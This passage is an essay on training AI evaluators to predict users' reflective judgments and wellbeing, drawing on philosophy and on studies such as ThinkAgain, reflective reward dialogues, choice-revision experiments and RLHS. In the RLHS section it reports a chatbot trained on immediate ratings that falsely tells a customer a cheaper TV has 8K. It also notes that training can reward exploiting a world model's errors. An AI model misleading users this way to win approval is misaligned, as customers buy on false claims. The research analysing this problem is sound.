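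These replies work better for an evaluator than for a theory of what wellbeing is. A theory that defines a person's good as the verdict of a fully informed self has a serious problem if no such self or verdict exists. An evaluator only has to predict what someone would think of an email after a week, and people can imagine both versions of an email well enough. But the objection goes beyond practical limits. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel writes that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A person who could live every life might not care about any of them the way people do now.

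### Why the adviser's view has authority

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks why a person should care what this informed self wants. She thinks a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and then wants her to be kinder. But if she has little empathy herself, this advice may not move her at all. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

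The difficulty is that the adviser may need new emotional capacities to understand the facts, and those capacities bring new concerns. Rosati also doubts that any one adviser could appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness, since appreciating either takes a certain kind of person. Someone who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin is convinced only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

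Rosati also argued that people can hold ideals about who they should become that conflict with their current motives, and that the full-information account leaves those ideals out. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that such ideals are themselves part of a person's motives. If the woman with the hurt friends wishes she were more considerate, the kinder adviser's advice reflects something she already wants. This reply doesn't apply to people who have no such wish.

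Sobel thinks people routinely defer to better-informed judges without feeling that someone is imposing alien values on them. For example, a visitor to a new town asks locals with similar tastes which restaurants are good. It would be strange to refuse to ask because the answer might give the visitor desires they don't yet have. This is convincing for restaurants, because the visitor already wants a good dinner, but much less convincing for the woman and her friends, because the adviser's extra information has changed what the adviser cares about.

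Norlin also notes that Rosati's arguments apply to theories on which the adviser knows everything about the options. They don't obviously apply to a theory that requires knowing only what the person is *capable* of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Murphy similarly thinks that a theory that requires less information might escape both Rosati's criticisms and Sobel's.

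This suggests that an evaluator shouldn't aim at a perfect adviser, even if a developer could build one. A user is more likely to accept the verdict of someone recognisably like themselves who has slept, read the care-home contract and heard the sibling's side of the story. But a modest procedure like this leaves out facts, and one of them may be crucial, such as the fact that the glass contains poison.

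### Different wordings of the same facts

Velleman's objection to Brandt applies even to a modest list of facts. The same fact can be presented in many ways, and what a person wants may depend on which presentation they encounter. Suppose the mother in the quarrel needs an operation. The doctor can report that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. The family can also watch a film of a patient recovering at home or read a widow's account of her husband's death on the operating table. The statistics are equivalent, and both stories may be true, but what the family wants will differ depending on which they hear or see.

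Brandt's demand for vividness makes this worse, since vivid representations differ more in their effects than dry ones. It also casts doubt on his claim that the process is free of values, because someone has to decide which film to show. A defender could require the person to consider the facts in every accurate form and then count only the desires that survive all of them. This would remove preferences that depend on wording. But it might leave the family with no preference about the operation, and someone would still have to decide how long to spend on each story.

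This problem arises when developers collect data for an evaluator. If a developer asks people to reconsider a choice after reading a summary of the facts, whoever writes the summary affects people's verdicts, even if the summary contains no errors.

### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raises a more basic question. If you want to know the time, changing your watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a flat battery could make the watch wrong. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch couldn't be wrong, and you would have no reason of this kind to change the battery.

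Subjectivists think that desires make things good. Enoch compares them to someone who believes that their watch determines what time it is, and asks why such a person would want to improve the watch. If subjectivists count actual desires, they have to accept that drinking the poison is good for the thirsty person. Counting informed desires gives more plausible answers, but the natural reason for informing someone is to help them find out what is good independently of their desires, and subjectivists deny that anything is. Enoch also thinks that plausible answers aren't enough to justify counting informed desires instead, since philosophers could construct many theories that give such answers.

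Sobel replied in 2009 that the facts which need clarifying are facts about the *options*. The thirsty person wants the glass as she imagines it, and the woman wants a marriage that isn't the one she would get, so neither desire is really for the thing itself. Accurate information makes sure their desires respond to the actual glass and the actual marriage. A subjectivist can explain why that matters without any independent standard of what is good.

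Sobel compares the procedure to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream flavour. The tester cleanses the person's palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry for each one, and varies the order. These steps help the person learn what each flavour is like. The tester doesn't need to know which flavour ought to win, and can even run the test blind. Sobel also thinks it unlikely that philosophers chose full information to rig the results, since critics have long complained that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

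This is a good answer to Enoch about why the user should be informed, and it also explains some conditions that don't seem to be about information. Anger can distort a user's picture of what will happen after they send the message, so waiting for calm may be like cleansing the palate. But Sobel's argument doesn't support conditions that don't improve the person's picture of the options. A designer who wants the reflective user to be more forgiving than the real one, or to have perfectly consistent values, needs another reason. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't ensure an accurate forecast. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

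Eden Lin (2019), in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize*, instead gives up idealisation. He introduces same-world subjectivism, the view that whether something is good for you depends on your attitudes in the world where you get it. If you eat the pineapple, you like it, so it is good for you. If the woman marries her sweetheart, she doesn't want the marriage once she is in it, so it is not good for her. Neither case requires a fully informed adviser, so Enoch's demand for a reason to idealise no longer applies.

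Lin's view would give an evaluator of wellbeing the more ordinary task of forecasting the attitudes a user will actually have if the assistant acts in a certain way. But it seems to count an option as good if the option itself causes the person to like it. Dale Dorsey holds that subjectivists must idealise, but not in the way most of them think. He thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how many purposes idealisation can serve in a theory.

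### When reasonable procedures disagree

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) grants that informed attitudes have some authority and asks which ones do. He had long treated a view of this kind as his best guess about ethics in general. He worries that many procedures for reflection look reasonable but may lead to different attitudes.

In one of his examples, an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to them. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Before reading it, the altruist might call its effect brainwashing, but afterward they would think they had seen something true about life. Whether a reflection procedure makes them an egoist depends on whether it includes the novel, and "full information" seems to require reading it.

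He makes the same point with machines that produce bliss. People who spend time in them come to regard bliss as the highest good, and a prospective user knows that the same would happen to them. Users might have learned how good these states are, or they might have become addicts who approve of their addiction. A person can therefore predict their own change of mind with complete accuracy and still not know whether to trust it.

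The order in which a user takes in information can change what they conclude from it. If the user in the quarrel first rereads thirty years of affectionate letters from the sibling and then reads the mother's medical notes, they may end up forgiving. If they start with the notes, they may read the letters as evidence that the sibling was charming but never there. They will have read the same documents either way, and the documents contain no evidence about which order was right.

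Carlsmith also doubts that a fully informed version of a person would still be much like them. A being that knew everything would be closer to a god, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light that he can't understand. When he leans towards a world of happy puppies instead, it tells him he is making a ridiculous mistake. He has no obvious way to tell whether it has discovered something precious or become an alien.

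Full information doesn't settle what a person should do when two things they value for their own sake conflict. Philosophers often recommend balancing judgments about particular cases against general principles until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. This still requires deciding how much weight to give a simple principle compared with a strong intuition. Carlsmith asks why the reflection should take place in "a cool hour, instead of a hot one", and thinks the facts don't answer this.

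Reflective judgments can still be useful. Carlsmith allows that the procedures might converge, and that partial agreement would be enough for many purposes. For example, none of his plausible idealised selves wants to devote its life to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. An evaluator could use agreement in the same way. Suppose the user would regret the sentences about the sibling's marriage after a day, after a week, and after talking to a friend, but their judgment of the complaint itself would depend on the procedure. The evaluator would have good grounds for flagging the sentences and much weaker grounds for scoring the complaint. A developer who collects judgments under only one procedure can't tell these cases apart.

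### Experiences that change the judge

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* describes ordinary decisions in which the choice of procedure can determine the answer. Paul distinguishes two effects an experience can have. It can teach you something you couldn't have learned without it, as seeing colour for the first time would, and it can change what you care about most. Having a child often does both. Paul also gives the imaginary example of becoming a vampire. Every vampire you ask says it is wonderful, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

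A person deciding whether to have a child could ask what they would want if they knew what parenthood was like. According to Paul, they can fully learn this only by becoming a parent, which may also change their priorities. Once they have the information, they are therefore no longer a neutral judge of the choice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people like the user would endorse having a child once they had one, and 80% would endorse staying childless if they had stayed childless. An evaluator trained on later endorsement would score the options at 0.9 and 0.8 and recommend having a child. But the two groups judge by different standards, and each might rate the other's life very low. The difference of 0.1 could easily reflect how strongly parenthood changes people's values rather than which life suits this user better.

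One response is to rely on what people with similar backgrounds report about their lives. Paul objects that people who choose this way give up deciding from their own point of view about what their future would be like. She suggests they can choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. This is sensible advice, but it gives an evaluator little to predict, because the answer depends on whether the person now wants to find out, not on how they would judge the choice later. The evaluator could at least report its prediction for each option separately and let the user compare them.

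### Preferences about one's own preferences

If facts don't determine a procedure, the obvious alternative is to consult the person's preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want to be free of that desire. One of Carlsmith's characters, Harriet, takes sadistic pleasure in the thought of a co-worker failing and wishes she didn't. An idealised Harriet without the sadism seems like a better guide to her values because that is who she wants to be.

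Many choices of reflection procedure depend on which of their own judgments a user trusts. One user distrusts anything they write while angry and would want a week to cool down. Another spent years suppressing complaints, has learned to trust their anger, and would see a calmer judgment as a return to the old habit. Both may be right about themselves. An evaluator that scores both by their judgment after a calm week applies the first user's preference to the second without the second user's input.

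Carlsmith finds three problems with leaving the choice to these higher-level preferences. A person can be as conflicted about the procedure as about the original question. It is also unclear why a preference should take priority merely because it is about another preference, since Harriet's wish to be kind and her wish to see the co-worker fail are both desires. And if her present preferences determine the procedure, she can't be mistaken about it. But people do change their minds about how to think. For example, someone may endorse a strict method of moral reasoning until it implies that they should give up something they love, and then reject the method.

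Choosing the procedure that the person would choose after reflection is circular, because that reflection needs a procedure too. Requiring that people approve of a procedure after going through it doesn't help, because brainwashing can easily pass that test. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well be grateful for the change. Adding more reflection doesn't provide a stopping point either. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would be a good standard, a hundred copies would seem to be a better one.

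A commenter on the essay proposes small steps, in which each slightly improved version of a person decides how to make the next improvement. This avoids letting a distant, unrecognisable self make all the decisions. The proposal resembles Christiano's repeated cycles of assistance and training and has a similar weakness. The commenter admits that an early step can shift the balance between conflicting desires, and later steps would then build on that shift.

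Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves are only "candidate advisors". What you would think after a calm week is a fact about you, and you still have to decide what to do about it. This adds a reason for OpenAI's rule against acting on a predicted decision. If the choice of reflection procedure is partly the user's own, an assistant that acts on the result of one procedure without telling the user has made that choice for them.

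### What the designer has to fix

A designer has to choose an evaluator's target before anyone can collect labels, so they can't wait for philosophers to settle these disputes. The table lists the choices, using the quarrel over the mother's care as the example.

| Choice | Main options | What changes in the sibling case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the user could have known when they sent the message, or also what happened afterwards; which facts, in what words and order | If the user knows about the sibling's angry reply, they may condemn a message that was reasonable to send |
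| Time | An hour, a day, a week, or several years | After a day the user regrets the whole message; after a week they regret only two sentences |
| State of mind | Calm, the user's usual mood, or the mood in which they trust themselves most | A user who habitually swallows complaints may trust the angry verdict more than the calm one |
| Advisers | Nobody, a friend, the sibling, a professional, or an AI system | A friend who dislikes the sibling may defend the sentences that the sibling would ask the user to cut |
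| Whose situation the question is about | What the informed self wants, or what it wants for the actual self | The informed user would ring the sibling, but would want the furious user to stay off the phone |

The people who supply the labels will always have some information and be in some mood. If the designer leaves a row blank, the rating software and the raters' working hours will determine that condition instead.

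The last row is the easiest to get wrong because the two questions sound similar. A calm, informed person may answer "What would you do if you knew all this?" by describing their own next step. Railton's question is "What would you want the person you were last night to have done?" Railton's question is usually better for an assistant that has to help people in the state they are in.

### Endorsement without wellbeing

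A designer who fills in every row has defined reflective endorsement, but not necessarily wellbeing, since the user may knowingly accept a damaging quarrel to get their mother better care. Partly to allow for such self-sacrifice, subjectivists since Mill have counted only some of a person's informed desires towards their wellbeing. Sobel admits that it has proved difficult to say which ones. For example, the user's wish to see their mother comfortable is clearly about somebody else, but their wish to be a good child is harder to classify.

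An evaluator trained on endorsement will score help with such a message highly, and for most purposes that seems right. People often have good reasons to do things that aren't best for them, and an assistant that steered them back towards their own interests would be paternalistic and selfish on their behalf. But a company that reported these scores as a measure of how much its product improves users' lives would be claiming something it hadn't measured.

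The gap between reflective endorsement and wellbeing can be wider outside subjectivism. Some philosophers think that friendship or knowledge is good for a person whether or not they would want it on reflection. On such a theory, reflective endorsement is at best evidence of wellbeing, and better conditions for reflection make that evidence more reliable, as a new battery does for Enoch's watch. A user who spends every evening in an experience machine might endorse those evenings under every reflection procedure that includes time in the machine. An objectivist can accept that prediction and still think the user would have been better off having dinner with a friend.

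## Training on judgments people make after more time and information

Once a designer has chosen the conditions for reflection, such as a calm week to think, people have to go through them before giving their judgments. Users can give a thumbs-up in a second, but many won't come back a week later to give a considered verdict. An evaluator of reflective judgments will therefore usually have many quick judgments to learn from and very few slow ones.

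Ought, a research organisation that studied machine learning and deliberation, says on its project page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single slow judgment could take five hours of thinking and research. At that rate, 100 hours of work could produce either 20 slow judgments, or ten slow judgments and 6,000 quick ones that take 30 seconds each.

Quick judgments are useful only if the model treats them as evidence about the slow ones. If a developer pools the two, the quick labels outweigh the slow ones, as they did with the angry draft. The developer can instead tell the model how long each person had. The model then learns a function h(q, u, t), the judgment that person u gives on question q after time t, and the developer uses its prediction for the longest time. Such a model could learn that people who quickly approve a recipe nearly always still approve of it later, but often change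 their minds after quickly approving an angry message.

The model needs some slow judgments of angry messages to learn that quick approval of them can be misleading. If all the slow judgments are about recipes, the training data gives it no evidence that quick approval is ever unreliable. A developer with a small budget should therefore collect slow judgments on cases where first reactions are likely to mislead, which requires guessing in advance which cases those are.

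### The Ought and Oxford project

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to train models on judgments people make after more time and information. It was a joint project of Ought and the University of Oxford, and Ought saw it partly as practice for the distillation step in Christiano's amplification scheme.

The team built a web app called ThinkAgain with two main tasks. In the first, people made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from general knowledge, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could not look anything up. In the second, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, but here they could search the web. The correct answers came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In both tasks, people answered with a probability between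 0 and 1.

Each person answered each question three times. For a Fermi estimate, they had 15 seconds to answer, then another 60 and another 180 in which they could change their answer. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The "slow" judgment came after about four minutes for Fermi estimates and eight for political statements, or sooner if the person stopped early.

The team collected more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people, most of them volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. Participants made 18,577 judgments on 2,379 questions in the Fermi task and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 statements in the political task. The median participant answered only five questions in each task.

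The researchers then hid some of the slow judgments and tested how well several algorithms could predict them. To simulate a developer with a small budget, they repeated the test after removing most of the slow judgments from the training data. In the most extreme version, slow judgments remained for only 3% of the person-question pairs. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities. Lower values are better.

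| Method | Fermi, all slow judgments kept | Fermi, 3% kept | Politics, all kept | Politics, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering (nearest neighbours) | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
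| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Know the truth, predict full confidence in it | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Know the truth, predict people's average answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Collaborative filtering recommends songs by finding people with similar tastes. The regression in the top row did not use the question's wording or the person's identity, yet it did as well as anything else. On political statements, it was only about 10% better than always predicting 50%.

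The two bottom rows are imaginary models with access to the right answers. One predicted that everyone would be certain of the truth, and it did far worse than predicting 50% every time, because people are often unsure or wrong. An evaluator can have the correct answer and still be bad at predicting what a person would say about it after eight minutes.

On Fermi questions, the best method kept about two-thirds of its advantage over predicting 50% when 97% of the slow judgments were removed. Quick and slow judgments in this dataset were very similar, so removing the slow ones did little harm, and the result is only limited encouragement for developers who can't afford many slow labels. The researchers had also deleted the person's own quick answer to most of the test questions, so the results don't show much about how well someone's first reaction predicts their later one.

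Evans and colleagues say in their abstract that the dataset was inadequate. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in accuracy. There were too few questions for an algorithm to learn from the text which ones people find hard. Many answers also carried little information, since people were nearly certain on easy questions and gave probabilities close to 50% on hard ones.

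Applying the work to personal decisions raises a further problem. Participants typically began unsure and grew more confident with time, and those who began confident were less likely to change their judgments. A model trained on such data would learn to predict that confident first reactions will last. That prediction would be wrong for the user who quarrelled with a sibling, who was completely confident in the first minute but later gave up that judgment.

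The project's third task was closer to what an evaluator of AI answers needs. Researchers rated how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, a question with no objectively correct answer. Too few volunteers took part for the team to use the results.

Ought has since discontinued ThinkAgain, and its modelling work is now mostly of historical interest. In 2018 the team tried language models but struggled to train them on so little data without overfitting, which means learning the examples instead of the pattern. Current language models have been trained on a great deal of text about whales and American politics, so they could use the wording of a question in a way the 2018 algorithms couldn't. Developers can also ask them to simulate a person's deliberation. Better models don't fix the project's other faults, though. If four minutes of thought barely changes people's answers,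 the labels contain little about reflection for any model to learn.

### A language model that asks questions first

A later project tried to learn more from each person instead of collecting a large dataset. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system in which a language model interviews someone about their values and then scores behaviour on that person's behalf. The approach draws on the psychological finding that people often form their preferences while considering an unfamiliar question, so they may give a quick label before they have formed a preference.

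The system first sorts examples of an AI agent's behaviour into clusters and shows the person one typical example from each. The person says in their own words what is right or wrong with it. The language model then predicts which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider. If someone objects whenever the agent enters another orchard, one suggested feature might be whether the owner is using the apples. The person explains why each feature does or doesn't matter to them. If their view has changed, they reassess the examples.

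Next, the model looks for a new example it is unsure about. It measures its uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where each p is the probability it gives to that label. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.90, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The person comments on the most uncertain example, and the whole conversation becomes part of the prompt. From then on the language model is the evaluator. It reads the conversation and a description of some new behaviour, and gives whichever label it finds more probable. Nobody changes the model's weights.

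In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully towards three others. They spent an average of 16 minutes in a reflective dialogue and then labelled 50 new scenarios. The evaluator's balanced accuracy was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. A similar language-model evaluator that had the examples and the person's explanations, but no dialogue, reached 59%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 5 to 13 percentage points.

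The second study used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which an autonomous car must stay on course or swerve, and the choice determines which people or animals die. Nine people took part. The reflective evaluator correctly predicted 65% of their choices, and the version without dialogue predicted 53%. The interval for the difference was 4 to 27 points.

A study of nine people is enough to justify testing the method again, but too small to show how much it helps. An average gain of 12 points could come from one person whose accuracy rose by 50 points and eight whose accuracy rose by 7. All the participants came from one university and were under 40. The first study is better evidence, and both studies found gains.

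Small neural networks trained on up to 30 labels from each person did worse than the dialogue system in one of Blair and colleagues' studies and better in the other. People disagreed a lot about respect, and a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance at 48%, while separate networks for each person averaged 59%. The dialogue system beat both after only four examples. People agreed more about the car, and there the best personal networks reached 79% and the best pooled ones 77%, compared with 65% for the dialogue system. The dialogue system ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the same design might do better today.

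It is less clear that reflection produced the gain. The reflective evaluator was given a longer conversation, so it may have had more information about what the person already thought, whether or not the dialogue made them think harder. The study also has no labels from before the dialogue, so the number of judgments that changed is unknown. Participants took about 15 seconds to label each of the 50 test scenarios, so the evaluator was predicting quick judgments by people who had recently reflected. Those may be a good target, but they are not considered judgments about each scenario.

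In interviews, several participants in the first study said that the model's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. The suggestions were meant to do this, but they also give the model some control over the judgments it will later predict. A model that always suggested property rights would probably lead more people to care about property rights. This is Velleman's problem about who picks the facts and the wording, because here the evaluator picks them.

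### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Testing whether reflection improves a judgment requires the same person's judgment before and after, and a way to tell a better judgment from a merely different one. Economists have run such tests with choices between gambles, using consistency as the standard of improvement. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has probably made a mistake, and a researcher can point out the conflict without saying which choice was wrong.

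Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Citing Railton among others, they justify their approach with the philosophical assumption that revised choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors. The students saw the same investments in several forms. For example, one screen might show two 50% chances in a row, and another might show the same prospect as a single 25% chance. When a student chose differently on the two screens, the software displayed both choices together with a question about whether it made sense for them to differ. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the exercise.

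Students who came back revised towards consistency in 46.0% of the conflicts they saw. The share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. Circular preferences, like the one among A, B and C, fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

Students might have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To check this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed, and the students changed only 1.9% of those. So people don't change their answers whenever they are asked to reconsider. But the screens for these pairs told students that their two choices matched, so the comparison can't rule out that students changed the other pairs just to avoid looking inconsistent.

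The second session provides better evidence. Agreement between the two sessions was 68.1% for the students' initial choices and 72.2% for their revised ones, a small gain but unlikely to be chance. If students had removed conflicts just to be rid of them, their revised choices shouldn't have matched across sessions any better than their initial ones. The gain therefore suggests that they were moving towards stable choices.

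The students also didn't give in on every rule. One rule says that you should make the same choice at a given point whether or not you turned down a safe option to get there. Students broke this rule in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. A student who only wanted to please the researchers would have started following this rule too. Some people apparently think that the option they turned down earlier matters to the later choice, and they may be right.

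Students' revised choices were slightly riskier overall, but Benjamin and colleagues estimate that this came from fewer errors, not from a change in the students' underlying attitude to risk. In their model, the variance of the errors fell by about 70% while average risk aversion showed no systematic change. If that is right, an evaluator trained on the first choices would learn roughly the same average attitude to risk as one trained on the revised choices, but from noisier data. The sibling case needs reflection that can overturn a judgment, not just reduce the errors in it.

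Students who revised a choice said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The second reason suggests that the procedure changed some preferences rather than only uncovering existing ones.

### A test for compliance

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested more directly whether people were only being obliging. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Accepting a rule meant letting it make a choice for them that could affect their payment. About 85% accepted each of six standard rules of rational choice, while only about 10% accepted the opposite rules. One of these opposite rules was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer C to A.

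Participants then chose between real gambles, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. When someone broke a rule they had accepted, the software showed them the conflict. They could change their choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only the independence rule. Under this rule, if you prefer gamble A to gamble B, you should still prefer A after both are mixed with the same chance of some third gamble.

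| | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence rule, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices in 47% of conflicts with a standard rule, but in only 20% of conflicts with an opposite rule, where they more often dropped the rule. If they had revised only to comply, they should have changed their choices as readily for a silly rule as for a sensible one. This difference is the best evidence in any of these experiments that people were thinking about what they wanted.

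The difference disappeared online, where people treated the independence rule and its opposite almost identically. The researchers suspect inattention and poor understanding. Even in the laboratory, the results for this particular rule and its opposite did not differ significantly. Most developers buy their labels from people working online, so the online result is the more relevant warning. A developer could copy the check cheaply by sometimes giving raters a bad reason to change their minds. If raters accept bad reasons as often as good ones, their revised judgments are no more reflective than the originals.

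People also get tired. In a version where choosing without a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last. An hour of reconsidering may therefore produce a few reflective judgments followed by many hurried ones, which a developer could easily mistake for firm convictions.

There are still few studies of this kind. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether people who break the rules of rational choice do so by mistake. Benjamin and colleagues review older work, which also has mixed results. When Breig and Feldman let people revisit earlier choices without pointing out any conflict, an index of consistency (maximum 1) rose only from 0.676 to 0.761. In a few experiments, asking people to write down reasons for a choice made them less sensitive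 to how the choice was worded, but it can make judgments worse when feelings matter. In the 1970s, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the independence rule, and people found the arguments against it more convincing.

A developer who wants reflective labels therefore needs to do more than give people extra time. Of these methods, showing people a specific conflict between two of their own judgments seems to work best. In the sibling case, an assistant could point out that the user asked yesterday for help staying close to the sibling but has just approved two sentences likely to make that harder. The user might cut the sentences or decide that closeness matters less than they thought. Either answer would be a more useful label than the first thumbs-up.

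### Opinions before and after briefing

Unlike pointing out a conflict, deliberative polls give people new facts about the world and a chance to discuss them with others. Researchers survey a sample of the public on a policy, give the participants briefing material, bring them together to discuss the policy and question experts, and then ask the same questions again. Blair and colleagues cite work on these polls by James Fishkin and Robert Luskin to support their claim that reflection gives people better-defined preferences.

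For training an evaluator, each person's answers before and after the discussion are more useful than the totals, which can hide most of the changes. Suppose 50 of 100 participants support a policy before the discussion and 50 support it afterwards. Nobody may have changed their mind, or 20 people may have switched in each direction. In the second case, a model that predicted everyone would keep their first answer would be wrong about 40 people.

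It is also harder to judge whether a change of opinion is an improvement in a deliberative poll than in the gamble experiments, because there is no rule for deciding which answer is more consistent. It would be a sign of improvement if the people who learned the most facts changed their opinions the most. If people mainly moved towards the majority in their own discussion group, that would suggest social pressure, although a majority can also have the better arguments. A comparison group that answers both surveys without the briefing would show how many people change their answers anyway. These checks can't reveal whether the briefing left out something important, since everyone who was briefed read the same material.

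The polls also ask about public policy, so a model trained on them might learn how people respond to evidence about energy prices but little about how they reconsider a quarrel. The closest equivalent for the sibling case would be to record the user's judgment of the draft, let them read the care-home contract and talk to a friend, and ask again before they send it. Even then, the user would be judging the message before seeing its effects.

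## Training on ratings people give once they know the consequences

A customer who asks a shop's chatbot which television to buy can only guess how good the advice is until the television arrives. A hindsight rating is one that a person gives after seeing real or simulated consequences. Real consequences take time, and collecting ratings of bad advice would mean letting people follow it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead, using a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

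### How hindsight simulation works

The main test case is an online shop with three televisions. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each one. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. They need one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and in many cases want to pay as little as possible. Training then goes like this:

1. The assistant answers the customer's questions.
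2. A larger language model, playing the customer, reads the conversation and buys one of the televisions or nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, produces the outcome. Here it reports whether the television has the feature the customer needed.
4. The simulated customer compares two such visits, knowing how each purchase turned out, and picks the service it found more satisfactory.
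5. The developer trains the assistant on these comparisons in the usual way.

Without step 3, this procedure is ordinary training on immediate approval. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained a second set of assistants this way, again with a language model giving the ratings. The assistants were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated both the customer and the world. Each of three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course) had 10,000 training comparisons.

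### Why advice can corrupt a forecast

The method depends on a distinction between two ways of estimating how well things will go for the user. Let U be the user's utility after the conversation ends:

U = sum over later steps t of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what the user does, r is how good that is for them, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The two estimates are

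foresight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from P(s | w)

The user's state of mind after the conversation is z, what they then believe about the world is b, and P is what the world model predicts from its own information, w. In both estimates, the user acts on what the assistant told them. The estimates differ only in whether the user's beliefs or the world model's information determines the result.

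In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest set that has it. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) both have 8K. Option B costs $1,010, but the chatbot's table doesn't list its resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings correctly named A and C as the 8K sets, then recommended B as the cheapest one with 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

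Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that B has 8K, and that a suitable set is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. The foresight value of buying B is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If a world model estimates that only one in five sets at that price has 8K, the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. A rater who goes by foresight will like the chatbot because it seems to have found an 8K set for $1,010. A more convincing lie would raise that rating but leave the hindsight value unchanged.

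The world model may be wrong about televisions. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Their results give this some support. When they replaced the large world model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, the customer's average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Training on immediate ratings gave −0.71. But an assistant can exploit an error it didn't cause. If the world model wrongly predicts that every set from one brand has 8K, training will reward the assistant for recommending that brand.

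Keeping the world model separate is also much easier for televisions than for the quarrel over the mother's care, because no table contains the sibling's reaction. Most of the world model's information about the sibling would come from the user's angry account, which the assistant's earlier replies may have made angrier. Including the conversation lets the assistant influence the forecast again, but if the developer leaves it out, the model can predict only how siblings in general respond to messages like this one.

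Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the simulation has to look. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the steps they don't see can shift the comparison between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest r − lowest r) / (1 − γ)

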